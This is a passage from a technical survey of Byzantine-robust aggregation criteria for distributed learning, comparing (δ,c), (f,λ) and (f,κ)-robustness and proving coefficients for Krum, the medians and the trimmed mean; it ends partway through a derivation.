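No rule can improve on a bound of order $\delta\rho^2$. To see why, take $\rho = 1$ and 17 workers, up to 4 of which may be Byzantine. Suppose first that all 17 are honest and each independently sends 2.06 with probability 2/17 and 0 otherwise. The expected squared distance between two of these values is 0.88, within the limit of 1.

Now suppose the honest workers all send 0, while the Byzantine workers send 2.06 as often as it would have appeared in the first case. They can do this whenever at most four such values are needed, which is true in about 96% of rounds. In those rounds the server receives the same values in both cases and must give the same answer, even though the true mean is 0.24 in the first case and 0 in the second.

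For general δ, the squared gap between the two means is $\delta\rho^2/4$. This gap does not depend on the number of workers, so adding workers at a fixed Byzantine fraction does not remove the error.

Karimireddy and colleagues state the lower bound as $\delta\rho^2$, but their proof supports only a fraction of that. The squared gap between the two means is four times smaller than $\delta\rho^2$, and a rule can reduce its worst-case error further by returning their midpoint. The order of magnitude is right, so the definition has the best possible dependence on δ and ρ, but a certificate with $c$ below 1 would not contradict the proof.

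### Centred clipping and its certificate

Centred clipping was the first rule with a certificate under this criterion. One pass replaces the current guess $v$ by

$$v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\right).$$

A smaller radius τ limits the Byzantine workers, who together can shift the result by up to δτ, but it also shortens honest vectors and so biases the result towards the guess. If the guess is within about ρ of the honest average, clipping shortens an honest vector by at most order $\rho^2/\tau$ in expectation. The two errors balance when τ is of order $\rho/\sqrt\delta$. Each is then of order $\rho\sqrt\delta$, and squaring gives the $\delta\rho^2$ in the definition. When δ = 0, the radius is infinite and the rule is the plain average.

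For δ up to 0.1 and identically distributed honest vectors, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after $l$ passes

$$\mathbb{E}\|v_l-\bar x_H\|^2\le 3\,(9.7\delta)^l\,\mathbb{E}\|v_0-\bar x_H\|^2+4000\,\delta\rho^2 .$$

With enough passes the first term becomes negligible, which leaves $c=4000$. Among 17 workers the certificate covers only one Byzantine worker, since two would exceed the 10% limit. The bound on the squared error is then about 235ρ². If the server could return the vector of one particular honest worker, the expected squared error would be at most ρ². The certificate therefore shows how the error scales with δ but doesn't give a useful bound for a group of this size.

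Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant, most of which comes from the repeated passes. At δ = 0.1, each pass in the proof reduces the inherited error by only about 3%, so the error that each pass adds builds up to 154ρ². Repeating their calculation at δ = 0.05 gives a constant of about 270. If the server has an independent starting guess whose expected squared error is at most ρ², one pass is enough, and their inequalities give a constant of about 48.

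The procedure covered by the proof also differs from the one people run. In the proof, the server splits the vectors at random, clips repeatedly on two thirds of them to find a good starting point, and makes a single pass over the remaining third. The split keeps the starting point independent of the vectors in the last pass. Karimireddy and colleagues believe the version without a split has a similar guarantee, but they do not prove it. Their default is one pass starting from the previous round's output, with τ = 100.

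A larger obstacle is the radius. The proof needs

$$\tau^2=\frac{2}{\sqrt3}\cdot\frac{(1-\delta)(3\rho^2+B^2)}{\delta},$$

where $B^2$ bounds the expected squared error of the current guess. The server knows neither ρ nor $B$. The formula printed in the paper is also 8/3 times larger than this one, which is the value that its algebra requires. With the printed radius, the error bound at δ = 0.1 grows from pass to pass instead of shrinking.

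The earlier counterexample to centred clipping, in which the honest workers all send 0 and the output is 2τ/17, depends on a fixed positive radius. In that example ρ = 0 and the starting guess is perfect, so the τ used in the certificate would be zero. Tests suggest that the choice of radius matters less against common attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues ran an image classification task with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and found that the final accuracy was very stable across radii of 0.1, 10 and 1000.

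### Rules that do not need to know ρ

In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues add a condition that excludes centred clipping in its certified form. An agnostic robust aggregator must satisfy the same error bound, but the server may set the rule using only δ, not ρ. The Byzantine fraction stays the same during training, while the distance between honest vectors changes from step to step. If the model is large enough to fit every worker's data, the honest gradients move closer together as training proceeds, and an agnostic rule becomes more accurate without retuning.

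This means that no threshold inside the rule may contain ρ. Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean meet this condition automatically. Scaling all their inputs by a positive factor scales their output by the same factor, so a proof can set ρ = 1 without loss of generality. Centred clipping with a fixed radius does not scale this way, and the bucketing paper leaves an adaptive radius as an open question.

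The agnostic definition is also meant for workers with different data, where ρ² has to cover the differences between their true gradients as well as the noise. The bucketing paper cites the certificate for centred clipping to explain the rule's good results on such data. However, the proof of that certificate assumes identically distributed honest vectors, so those results still lack a proof.

### Average instead of pairwise distance

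Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, replaced the bound on every honest pair with a bound on the average over pairs. With $h$ honest workers, their condition is

$$\frac{1}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i,j\in H}\mathbb{E}\|x_i-x_j\|^2\le\rho^2 .$$

In the earlier example, where eight honest workers send 1 and five send 0, the largest squared distance between two honest values is 1 and the average is 0.51. The gap is wider when a single honest worker differs from the rest. If twelve honest workers send 0 and one sends 10, the largest squared distance is 100 but the average is about 15.

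A certificate for the average version is stronger because it allows less error on the same inputs, but it is harder to prove because any particular honest pair may be far apart. It is easier to apply to training, since the usual heterogeneity assumption limits the mean squared distance of the workers' gradients from their average without setting a separate limit for each pair. The average over pairs is also a fixed multiple of the honest spread (13/6 for 13 honest workers), which simplifies comparison with (f,κ)-robustness.

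Gorbunov and colleagues call the difference between the two versions very subtle. They show that bucketing, which averages the vectors in small random groups before applying the rule, turns a bound on the average into a bound for each fixed pair of groups of honest workers. The existing proofs for Krum and the medians with bucketing then carry over.

### Fixed workers and selected workers

The original definition bounds $\mathbb{E}\|x_i-x_j\|^2$ only for fixed $i$ and $j$. As in Krum's 2017 certificate, the vector that Krum selects need not be typical, so the bound does not apply to it even if it always comes from an honest worker.

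For example, let 17 honest workers each send $\sqrt{17}\approx 4.1$ with probability 1/17 and 0 otherwise. The expected square is 1 for any fixed worker's value but 10.9 for the largest value, because at least one worker sends 4.1 in 64% of rounds. A proof that replaces the selected vector by the most distant one can therefore lose a factor of order $n$.

Karimireddy and colleagues avoid this factor with a different argument, which requires that fewer than a quarter of Krum's inputs be Byzantine. The argument bounds Krum's expected squared error by a constant times ρ², without a factor of δ. In their certificate for Krum with bucketing, the factor of δ comes from averaging within groups.

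### Using the criterion

A convergence proof uses the criterion as a single inequality about the rule. Fedin and Gorbunov (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient*, apply it to a method whose workers reduce sampling noise by comparing each data point's gradient with its gradient at an older parameter vector. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the gradient at one data point and $b$ the batch size. Each honest vector differs from the full gradient by two sampling errors, each with variance at most $\sigma^2/b$. Its expected squared deviation is at most $4\sigma^2/b$, so the expected squared distance between two honest vectors is at most $8\sigma^2/b$.

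From this, the criterion directly gives a bound of $8c\delta\sigma^2/b$ on the squared aggregation error, and the proof uses no other property of the rule. Doubling the batch size halves the bound. The bound does not require the gradient to exceed any threshold, so it still holds near a minimum, where the condition for (α,f)-Byzantine resilience usually fails.

This makes the criterion a good choice for stochastic gradients, because their typical distances can be bounded even though a single draw may be extreme. It also suits rules that are themselves random, such as bucketing, which may happen to spread the Byzantine workers across as many groups as possible. An expectation weights that grouping by its probability, while a guarantee for every grouping must cover it however unlikely it is.

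Because the criterion bounds only the expected squared error, a rule can satisfy it and still make large errors in some rounds. For example, a rule could return the honest average in 99 rounds out of 100 and miss it by $10\rho\sqrt{c\delta}$ in the remaining one. Markov's inequality guarantees only that the squared error exceeds ten times the bound with probability at most 1/10, which allows an average of up to 1,000 such rounds in 10,000 training steps. Small errors can also accumulate if the Byzantine workers push in the same direction every time, which is why Karimireddy and colleagues combine the rule with momentum, a running average of each worker's past gradients. If one bad step could ruin the model, the server needs a rule whose error bound holds for every possible set of inputs.

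## Judging a rule by worst-case error: (f,κ)-robustness and conversions between criteria

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* introduced a worst-case criterion in 2022, and Allouah and colleagues refined it into (f,κ)-robustness a year later in *Fixing by Mixing*. Bareilles and colleagues describe (f,κ)-robustness as the currently accepted notion. A coefficient proved under it converts into a constant for each of the older criteria, but converting in the other direction gives a much looser bound or fails.

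### The forerunner: (f,λ)-resilient averaging

Earlier convergence proofs had each relied on their own assumptions about the gradients, such as a Gaussian-like distribution or noise that vanishes near a minimum, which made their guarantees hard to compare. The 2022 paper put a condition on the rule alone. A rule $F$ is (f,λ)-resilient averaging if, for all vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ workers,

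$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|\le\lambda\,\max_{i,j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\|,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the mean of the vectors from $S$. A smaller λ is better.

Some rules fail $(f,\kappa)$-robustness even when the honest workers agree completely. Comparative gradient elimination, for example, drops the $f$ longest vectors and averages the rest. If 13 honest workers send 1 and four Byzantine workers send 0, it drops four of the ones and returns 9/13 instead of 1.

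The definition's weakness is that a single honest worker can determine the right-hand side. In the earlier example, where twelve honest workers send 0 and one sends 10, a rule with λ = 0.5 may miss the honest average by 5. If 1,299 honest workers send 0 and one sends 10, the honest average is below 0.01, but the rule may still miss it by 5. The largest squared distance is 100 in both cases, while the honest spread falls from 7.1 to 0.08.

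### The definition of (f,κ)-robustness

Allouah and colleagues replaced the largest distance with the spread. For $f<n/2$, a rule $F$ is (f,κ)-robust if, for all vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ workers,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 .$$

With κ = 0.5, a rule's output may differ from the honest average by at most 1.9 with twelve zeros and 0.2 with 1,299 zeros.

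The definition requires the bound to hold for all vectors, so it contains no probabilities and no model of the attacker. The bound covers anything the Byzantine workers could send, regardless of what they know or whether they collude. It also covers honest vectors that would almost never occur in training, so κ can be larger than a typical round requires.

"Every set $S$" means that the rule must do well whichever workers are honest. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, there are 2,380 possible honest sets, and the rule gives one output for all of them. MultiKrum's output on the eight ones and nine zeros is exactly right for some of these sets, but for others its squared error is 0.40 times the spread. Its κ must therefore be at least 0.40.

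The definition uses only sets of exactly $n-f$ workers, but the same κ holds when fewer than $f$ workers are Byzantine. Let $H$ be the larger honest set. We average the inequality over all subsets $S$ of $H$ of size $n-f$. The left-hand side averages to at least $\|F-\bar x_H\|^2$, because the subset means $\bar x_S$ average to $\bar x_H$. The average spread of the subsets is at most the spread of $H$. The server therefore needs only an upper bound on the number of Byzantine workers.

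### From κ to λ and c

The conversions rest on an identity that links pairwise distances to the spread. If the mean on the left covers all ordered pairs of workers in $S$, including each worker paired with itself, then

$$\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2=2\,\operatorname{mean}_{i}\,\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 .$$

We can prove that the mean squared distance over ordered pairs is twice the spread by writing $x_i-x_j$ as $(x_i-\bar x_S)-(x_j-\bar x_S)$ and expanding the square. The cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero, and each of the two squared terms averages to the spread. For eight ones and five zeros, 80 of the 169 ordered pairs differ, so the mean squared distance is 0.473, twice the spread of 0.237.

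The mean squared distance cannot exceed the largest, so the spread is at most half the largest squared distance. An (f,κ)-robust rule is therefore (f,λ)-resilient averaging with

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\kappa/2}.$$

A footnote in the main text of *Fixing by Mixing* gives the relation as κ = √λ, which does not follow from the proof in the appendix. Guaranteeing λ = 0.1 requires κ = 0.02 according to the appendix, but κ = 0.32 would be enough according to the footnote.

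For the (δ,c) criterion, take expectations of both sides of the definition. If $\mathbb{E}\|x_i-x_j\|^2\le\rho^2$ for every honest pair, the expected spread is at most $\rho^2/2$, so the expected squared error is at most $\kappa\rho^2/2$. Setting this equal to $c\delta\rho^2$ with $\delta=f/n$ gives

$$c=\frac{\kappa n}{2f}.$$

With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, κ = 0.5 gives λ = 0.5 and c ≈ 1.06. The conversion is slightly sharper for the version of (δ,c) that averages over pairs of distinct honest workers, because that average excludes each worker's zero distance to itself. In that version, $c\delta=\frac{\kappa}{2}\bigl(1-\frac{1}{n-f}\bigr)$, which makes c 8% lower with 13 honest workers.

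This $c$ holds only for one choice of $n$ and $f$. The full (δ,c) definition requires a single $c$, which the conversion gives only if κ shrinks at least in proportion to $f/n$. The coefficients of Krum and the medians do not shrink that fast.

Proving κ first and then converting can give a better constant than proving λ directly. For the coordinate-wise median, the 2022 paper's λ grows with the model's dimension up to a ceiling that depends on $n$ and $f$. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, that ceiling is 4.7, whereas the κ that Allouah and colleagues prove converts to λ = 2.0 in any dimension.

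### From κ to the direction of the step

For identically distributed honest gradients, κ also gives (α,f)-Byzantine resilience. Let the honest vectors be independent draws with mean $g$ and total noise $s$, and suppose that which workers are Byzantine does not depend on the draws. The expected honest spread is then slightly below $s^2$, so the expected squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most $\kappa s^2$. The honest average has mean $g$, and therefore

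$$\|\mathbb{E}F-g\|=\|\mathbb{E}(F-\bar x_H)\|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|F-\bar x_H\|^2}\le\sqrt{\kappa}\,s .$$

The expected output lies in a ball of radius $\sqrt\kappa\,s$ around the gradient. If this radius is smaller than $\|g\|$, the direction condition holds with $\sin\alpha=\sqrt\kappa\,s/\|g\|$. This argument avoids the gap in Krum's 2017 certificate because $\bar x_H$ averages all the honest vectors rather than a selection.

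(α,f)-resilience also requires bounds on the output's moments, which also follow from κ. The mean of the honest squared norms $\|x_i\|^2$ equals the squared norm of the honest average plus the honest spread, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\|F\|$ is at most $\sqrt{1+\kappa}$ times the root mean square of the honest norms. This gives $\mathbb{E}\|F\|^r\le(1+\kappa)^{r/2}\,\mathbb{E}\|G\|^r$ for $r=2,3,4$.

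Bareilles and colleagues credit this implication to *Fixing by Mixing*, but that paper's appendix comparing robustness definitions proves only the conversions to λ and $c$. It is therefore better to support the implication with the short argument above than with a citation to that paper.

Allouah and colleagues prove a κ of about 8.7 for the adapted Krum with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, so the gradient has to be only 2.9 times as long as the noise. The 2017 guarantee for the original Krum required it to be 9.7 times as long, or about 11 after the repair.

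κ also gives a warning where the 2017 condition gave none, on the eight ones and nine zeros with exact gradients. The spread includes differences between the workers' data. Krum's κ cannot be below 1.6, because that is its error on these inputs, so the guaranteed distance from the honest average is at least 0.615. This is the full length of the honest average, so the bound does not rule out an output of 0.

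### What the older criteria imply about κ

A finite λ does imply a finite κ, but the conversion weakens the guarantee. If two honest vectors are a distance $D$ apart, their squared deviations from the mean sum to at least $D^2/2$, so the spread is at least $D^2/(2(n-f))$. This gives $\kappa=2(n-f)\lambda^2$. Converting κ to λ and back multiplies κ by $n-f$, which is 13 in the running example.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, as minimum-diameter averaging shows. The 2022 paper proves λ = 2f/(n−f) for this rule, or 0.62 with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. If nine honest workers send 0, three send 0.05 and one sends 10, while the Byzantine workers send −9.9, the 13 vectors with the smallest diameter are the nine zeros and all four Byzantine vectors. The rule then returns about −3.05, with a squared error 2.1 times the honest spread. With 170 workers, 40 of them Byzantine and still sending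 −9.9, and with 90 honest workers sending 0, 39 sending 0.05 and one sending 10, the proven λ is unchanged, but the squared error is about 13 times the spread.

Whether a (δ,c) certificate implies a κ depends on what the certificate covers. A constant vector is a random vector with no noise, so one can substitute any fixed honest vectors into the definition. This removes the expectation and gives a worst-case bound with $\lambda=\sqrt{c\delta}$. If the certificate uses the average over honest pairs, the same substitution gives $\kappa=2c\delta\,\frac{n-f}{n-f-1}$, which exactly reverses the sharper conversion from κ.

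This argument requires a deterministic rule, because with a randomized rule such as bucketing, an expectation over the rule's own random choices remains. The certificate must allow honest workers to have different distributions, since constants with the same distribution are all equal and have no spread. The rule also must not depend on ρ. Centred clipping does depend on ρ, and with any fixed positive radius it has no finite κ, as shown by the earlier counterexample from *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*.

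(α,f)-resilience implies none of the other criteria. Halving the output of any (f,κ)-robust rule gives a counterexample. When all honest workers send the same non-zero vector $v$, the halved rule returns $v/2$ although the spread is zero, so it fails the other criteria for every finite κ, λ and $c$. But its expected output is within $\frac12\|g\|+\frac12\sqrt\kappa\,s$ of the gradient. This is less than $\|g\|$ whenever $\sqrt\kappa\,s<\|g\|$, so the halved rule is (α,f)-resilient under the same noise condition as the original rule.

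| Proved | Implied | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| κ | λ = √(κ/2) | none |
| κ | c = κn/(2f) | f ≥ 1; holds for this n and f |
| κ | sin α = √κ · s/‖g‖ | identically distributed honest gradients; √κ · s < ‖g‖ |
| λ | κ = 2(n−f)λ² | none |
| c | κ = 2(n−f)cδ | deterministic rule, set without ρ; certificate covers fixed honest vectors |
| α | no κ, λ or c | none |

### Measuring spread by the largest eigenvalue

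The honest spread sums the variance over all $d$ coordinates, so it can be large even when the honest vectors differ little in any one direction. For example, if each worker adds independent privacy noise of variance $v$ to every coordinate, the spread grows by about $dv$.

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) therefore bounds the squared error by κ times the largest eigenvalue of the honest vectors' covariance matrix, which is the mean of $u_iu_i^{\top}$ over the honest workers, where $u_i$ is the deviation of worker $i$'s vector from the honest average. The largest eigenvalue is the variance in the direction in which the honest vectors differ most, while the spread is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The paper calls its condition "(f,κ)-robust averaging", which is easy to confuse with (f,κ)-robustness. With the geometric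 or coordinate-wise median, the upper bound on the extra error from combining privacy with robustness has an additional factor of $d$, which the eigenvalue version removes.

The largest eigenvalue never exceeds the spread, so a coefficient for the eigenvalue version is also valid for (f,κ)-robustness. Converting the other way multiplies κ by at most $\min(d, n-f-1)$, because the covariance matrix of $n-f$ vectors has at most $n-f-1$ non-zero eigenvalues. For 13 honest workers the factor is at most 12, even if the model has a billion parameters. Noise of variance 1 in a million coordinates nearly reaches this limit, with a spread of about 923,000 and a largest eigenvalue of about 77,000. The eigenvalue version therefore matters most when there are many workers.

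*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) generalises the definition to any norm of the covariance matrix and puts the possible gain at a factor of $\sqrt d$. That factor comes from comparing the largest eigenvalue with the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared eigenvalues), which can be much smaller than the spread. Compared with the spread, the bound on the squared error can improve by a factor of $d$ if there are more than $d$ honest workers.

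Few rules have a good coefficient under this version. Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), from the 2023 privacy paper, examines every set of $n-f$ vectors and averages the set whose covariance matrix has the smallest maximum eigenvalue. Its κ is of order $f/n$, but the number of sets grows from 2,380 for 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, to about $10^{39}$ for 170 workers, 40 of them Byzantine. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) describes SMEA as having the lowest known error when workers must protect their data from the server, but requiring a prohibitive amount of computation.

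The covariance-agnostic filter, which Gaucher and colleagues list with a κ of order $f/(n-2f)$, needs less computation. It repeatedly finds the direction in which the received vectors vary most and reduces the weight of vectors that lie far out along it. Because it avoids the search over sets, it can handle the large groups of workers for which the eigenvalue version is most useful.

### Bounding the distance without squares

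Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, use a version of the criterion without squares:

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_H\|\le\frac{K}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|x_i-\bar x_H\| .$$

They write κ for the coefficient, but this report uses $K$ to avoid confusion with the coefficient in the squared version. They let the bound on how fast the gradient changes grow with the gradient's size, as $L_0 + L_1\|\nabla f\|$, so a step that is safe in a flat region may overshoot badly in a steep one. To prevent this, the server rescales the aggregated vector to length 1 before multiplying it by the learning rate γ. The guaranteed progress in one step is then about $\gamma\|\nabla f\|$ minus $2\gamma$ times the distance between the aggregated vector and the true gradient. Because this distance is not squared, the proof can directly use a robustness bound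 on the unsquared distance.

A mean distance is never larger than the root mean square distance, so a rule with coefficient $K$ is also (f,κ)-robust with $\kappa=K^2$. Conversely, an (f,κ)-robust rule has coefficient $K=\sqrt{\kappa(n-f)/2}$, which is about 2.5 times $\sqrt{\kappa}$ for 13 honest workers. The geometric median avoids this extra factor because the usual proof of its κ bounds the distance first and squares it at the end.

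The unsquared version has a serious drawback when few workers are Byzantine. Suppose $n-f$ workers send 0 and $f$ send 1. The zeros could be the honest workers, so the rule must return 0. But the honest workers could also be the $f$ ones and $n-2f$ of the zeros. Their average is then $f/(n-f)$ and their mean distance from it is $2f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$, so

$$K\ge\frac{n-f}{2(n-2f)}>\frac12 .$$

This holds even for one Byzantine worker among a million. The guarantee of Bolatov and colleagues leaves a gradient norm of up to $4K\zeta$, where $\zeta^2$ bounds the heterogeneity, and $4K\zeta$ is always above $2\zeta$ if any worker may be Byzantine. With exact gradients, a squared certificate instead bounds the aggregation error by $\sqrt\kappa\,\zeta$, which shrinks with the Byzantine fraction if κ does.

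### Choosing a criterion

(f,κ)-robustness should be the usual choice because it accounts for differences between the workers' data and bounds the error in every round. If a convergence theorem uses λ or $c$, one can convert κ. For a rule that makes random choices, such as bucketing, a (δ,c) certificate that averages over honest pairs is often more informative.

When workers add privacy noise, the decision depends on the number of workers. With 17 workers, SMEA's search is feasible, but the change of measure improves the bound by a factor of at most 12. With thousands of workers, the possible gain is much larger, and the covariance-agnostic filter is the realistic option. The unsquared version is best kept for methods that normalise their steps. It is a poor basis for comparing rules when few workers are Byzantine, because even the best rule has a coefficient above 1/2.

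There is little reason to prove a new λ directly, because one follows from κ and a direct proof gives less information about the typical honest worker. (α,f)-resilience is still useful for a rule that deliberately shortens its output, which may have no finite κ.

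## Proving a coefficient for Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean

A rule is (f,κ)-robust if it satisfies an inequality for all inputs and all possible honest sets. Allouah and colleagues proved this for Krum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. Their proofs are short, and most of the steps also work for other rules.

Each proof starts by fixing an arbitrary set $S$ of $n-f$ workers. Let

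$$D=\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

be the total squared deviation in $S$, which is $n-f$ times the spread. If the squared error is at most $C\cdot D$ for every input and every $S$, then the rule is (f,κ)-robust with $\kappa=(n-f)\,C$. In the example of eight ones and nine zeros, $D=40/13\approx 3.08$ for the true honest set.

### Krum: bound the score, then use the overlap

Suppose Krum picks $x_k$, and let $N_k$ again be the set of its $n-f$ nearest vectors. To keep the algebra short, scores here are sums of squared distances instead of means, which does not change which vector Krum picks.

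1. For any worker $j$ in $S$, the score of $x_j$ is at most the sum of its squared distances to the vectors of $S$, because $N_j$ contains the nearest $n-f$ vectors. The average of that sum over all $j$ in $S$ is $2D$, by the identity that links pairwise distances to the spread. Krum's choice has the lowest score of all, so its score is at most $2D$.
2. $N_k$ and $S$ each contain $n-f$ of the $n$ workers, so they have at least $(n-f)+(n-f)-n=n-2f$ workers in common.
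3. For each common worker $i$, $\|x_k-\bar x_S\|^2\le 2\|x_k-x_i\|^2+2\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$. Adding these inequalities over the common workers gives at most twice the score plus $2D$ on the right, so $(n-2f)\,\|x_k-\bar x_S\|^2\le 6D$.

The result is

$$\kappa=\frac{6(n-f)}{n-2f}=6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right),$$

or 8.7 for 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. The proof never asks whether $x_k$ came from an honest worker, and it takes no expectations, so it avoids the selection problem in the 2017 certificate.

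On the eight ones and nine zeros, Krum returns 0 with a score of 4, below the limit $2D\approx 6.2$. Its neighbourhood and the honest set share five zeros and four ones, which is the minimum overlap of nine. The last step bounds nine times the squared error by 18.5, but the true value is 3.4. Most of this gap comes from the factors of 2, which are unnecessary for the five zeros because $x_k=x_i$ there.

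Those factors of 2 can be tuned. In the general inequality, which Bareilles and colleagues recall, they become $1+\alpha$ and $1+1/\alpha$ for any $\alpha>0$. Choosing $\alpha=1/\sqrt2$ lowers the 6 in the coefficient slightly, to $3+2\sqrt2\approx 5.83$. Their own analysis of Krum improves the coefficient more.

An earlier proof by Karimireddy and colleagues works only when fewer than a quarter of the inputs are Byzantine. They bound the distances to Byzantine neighbours from below, and each bound reduces the multiple of the squared error on the left. Step 3 instead drops these squared distances, which are never negative, so the proof works for every $f<n/2$.

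The same steps prove a coefficient for the original Krum, which uses one fewer neighbour. The bound on the score still holds, but the overlap falls to $n-2f-1$, so $\kappa=6(n-f)/(n-2f-1)$ whenever $n>2f+1$. For code that follows the 2017 definition, $\kappa$ is therefore 9.75 with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine.

*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) adapts the argument to a rule that finds the $n-f$ vectors with the smallest total squared deviation and returns their mean. By definition, the total for the selected set is at most $D$, and this bound replaces the bound of $2D$ on Krum's score. The other two steps then give $\kappa=4(1+f/(n-2f))$, or 5.8 in the running example.

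### The geometric median: compare the output with the honest average

Let $y$ be the geometric median, $r=\|y-\bar x_S\|$ its error, and $a_i=\|x_i-\bar x_S\|$. By the triangle inequality, $\|y-x_i\|$ is at least $r-a_i$ for the $n-f$ workers in $S$ and at least $a_i-r$ for the other $f$. Adding these bounds gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\|y-x_i\|\ \ge\ (n-2f)\,r+\sum_{i\notin S}a_i-\sum_{i\in S}a_i .$$

Since $y$ minimises the sum of distances, the left-hand side is at most the sum of distances from $\bar x_S$, which is $\sum_{i\notin S}a_i+\sum_{i\in S}a_i$. The distances of the workers outside $S$ cancel, however large they are, leaving

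$$(n-2f)\,r\le 2\sum_{i\in S}a_i .$$

Bolatov and colleagues stop here, which gives the coefficient $2(1+f/(n-2f))$ for their unsquared criterion. For (f,κ)-robustness, one squares both sides and uses $(\sum_{i\in S} a_i)^2\le (n-f)D$. This gives

$$\kappa=4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2,$$

or 8.3 in the running example.

The proof requires an exact minimiser, but servers compute the geometric median only approximately. Suppose the server accepts any point whose sum of distances is within 0.01% of the minimum. If 13 honest workers send 0 and four Byzantine workers send one million, the minimum is four million, so the server tolerates an excess of 400. Each unit the output moves towards the Byzantine values adds 13 − 4 = 9 to the sum, so the server could accept 44 although the honest workers all sent 0. The error grows with the Byzantine values, so a relative tolerance gives no finite κ.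 With an absolute tolerance $\eta$ on the sum, the same proof bounds the extra error by $\eta/(n-2f)$.

### From single numbers to vectors

Allouah and colleagues prove that if a coordinate-wise rule is (f,κ)-robust for single numbers, it is robust for vectors with the same f and κ. For a fixed $S$, the squared error in each coordinate is at most κ times the spread of that coordinate over $S$. A squared length is the sum of the squared coordinates, so adding these bounds shows that the squared error of the whole vector is at most κ times the spread of the vectors over $S$.

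The set $S$ must be the same in every coordinate, but its members may have extreme values in one coordinate and middling values in another. The scalar bound must therefore hold for every $S$.

In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the coordinate-wise median also has $\kappa=4(1+f/(n-2f))^2$. The number of parameters does not matter.

Earlier bounds for this rule grew with the dimension $d$. For the median with bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues bounded the variance of each coordinate by the variance of the whole vector, then summed over coordinates, which counted the total variance $d$ times. Using each coordinate's own share of the variance avoids this factor of $d$, even with Euclidean norms, which they suspected were its source.

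*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* lost a similar factor by using the largest distance between honest vectors. Each coordinate's range can come from a different pair of workers, so the squared ranges can add up to far more than any pair's squared distance. For example, if each of 13 honest workers sends 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in the other 12, every coordinate has a range of 1 and the squared ranges add up to 13, but the squared distance between any two vectors is only 2. In the same example, the spreads of the coordinates add up to exactly the spread of the vectors, 12/13.

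### The trimmed mean: cancel the shared values

By the same lemma, it is enough to study the trimmed mean of $n$ numbers. Let $I$ be the $n-2f$ workers whose values the rule keeps, and write $u_i=x_i-\bar x_S$. The trimmed mean's error is the average of $u_i$ over $I$. Because the $u_i$ over $S$ sum to zero, we can subtract them without changing anything:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{n-2f}\left(\sum_{i\in I\setminus S}u_i-\sum_{i\in S\setminus I}u_i\right).$$

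The values in both $I$ and $S$ cancel, leaving at most $f$ kept values from outside $S$ and at most $2f$ trimmed values from $S$. The rest of the proof has three steps.

1. The square of a sum of at most $3f$ numbers is at most $3f$ times the sum of their squares.
2. Suppose that the rule keeps $q$ values from outside $S$. At most $f-q$ outsiders are then among the $f$ largest values, so at least $q$ of those belong to $S$, and the same holds for the $f$ smallest. We can therefore pair each kept outsider with its own trimmed member of $S$ above it and another below it. The outsider lies between the two, so it is no further from $\bar x_S$ than the more distant one. Hence the squares over $I\setminus S$ add up to no more than those over $S\setminus I$, and doubling the second sum covers both.
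3. The sum of squares over $S\setminus I$ is at most $D$.

The squared error is therefore at most $6fD/(n-2f)^2$, and

$$\kappa=\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right),$$

or 3.9 in the running example.

Each step can lose a constant factor. On the eight ones and nine zeros, we can count the four Byzantine zeros among the trimmed values, since all the zeros are equal. Only the terms for the four trimmed ones remain, so using $3f=12$ in step 1 loses a factor of 3. Step 2 loses a factor of 2 by doubling the sum, although no outsider survived. Step 3 loses a factor of 5.2 by replacing a sum of 0.59 with 3.08. Together these factors turn a true ratio of 0.12 into the certified 3.9.

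The steps lose less on other inputs, but no input makes every step exact. With $f$ surviving outsiders, step 1 is exact only if all $3f$ remaining deviations have the same size. Step 2 is exact only if, for each outsider, one of the two trimmed values paired with it equals the average. Both conditions can hold only if all these deviations are zero.

Cancelling shared values also improves the bound for the mean of the set with the smallest total squared deviation. Call this set $T$. The deviations over $T$ from $\bar x_T$ sum to zero, as do those over $S$ from $\bar x_S$. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

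$$|T\cap S|\,(\bar x_T-\bar x_S)=\sum_{i\in T\setminus S}(x_i-\bar x_T)-\sum_{i\in S\setminus T}(x_i-\bar x_S).$$

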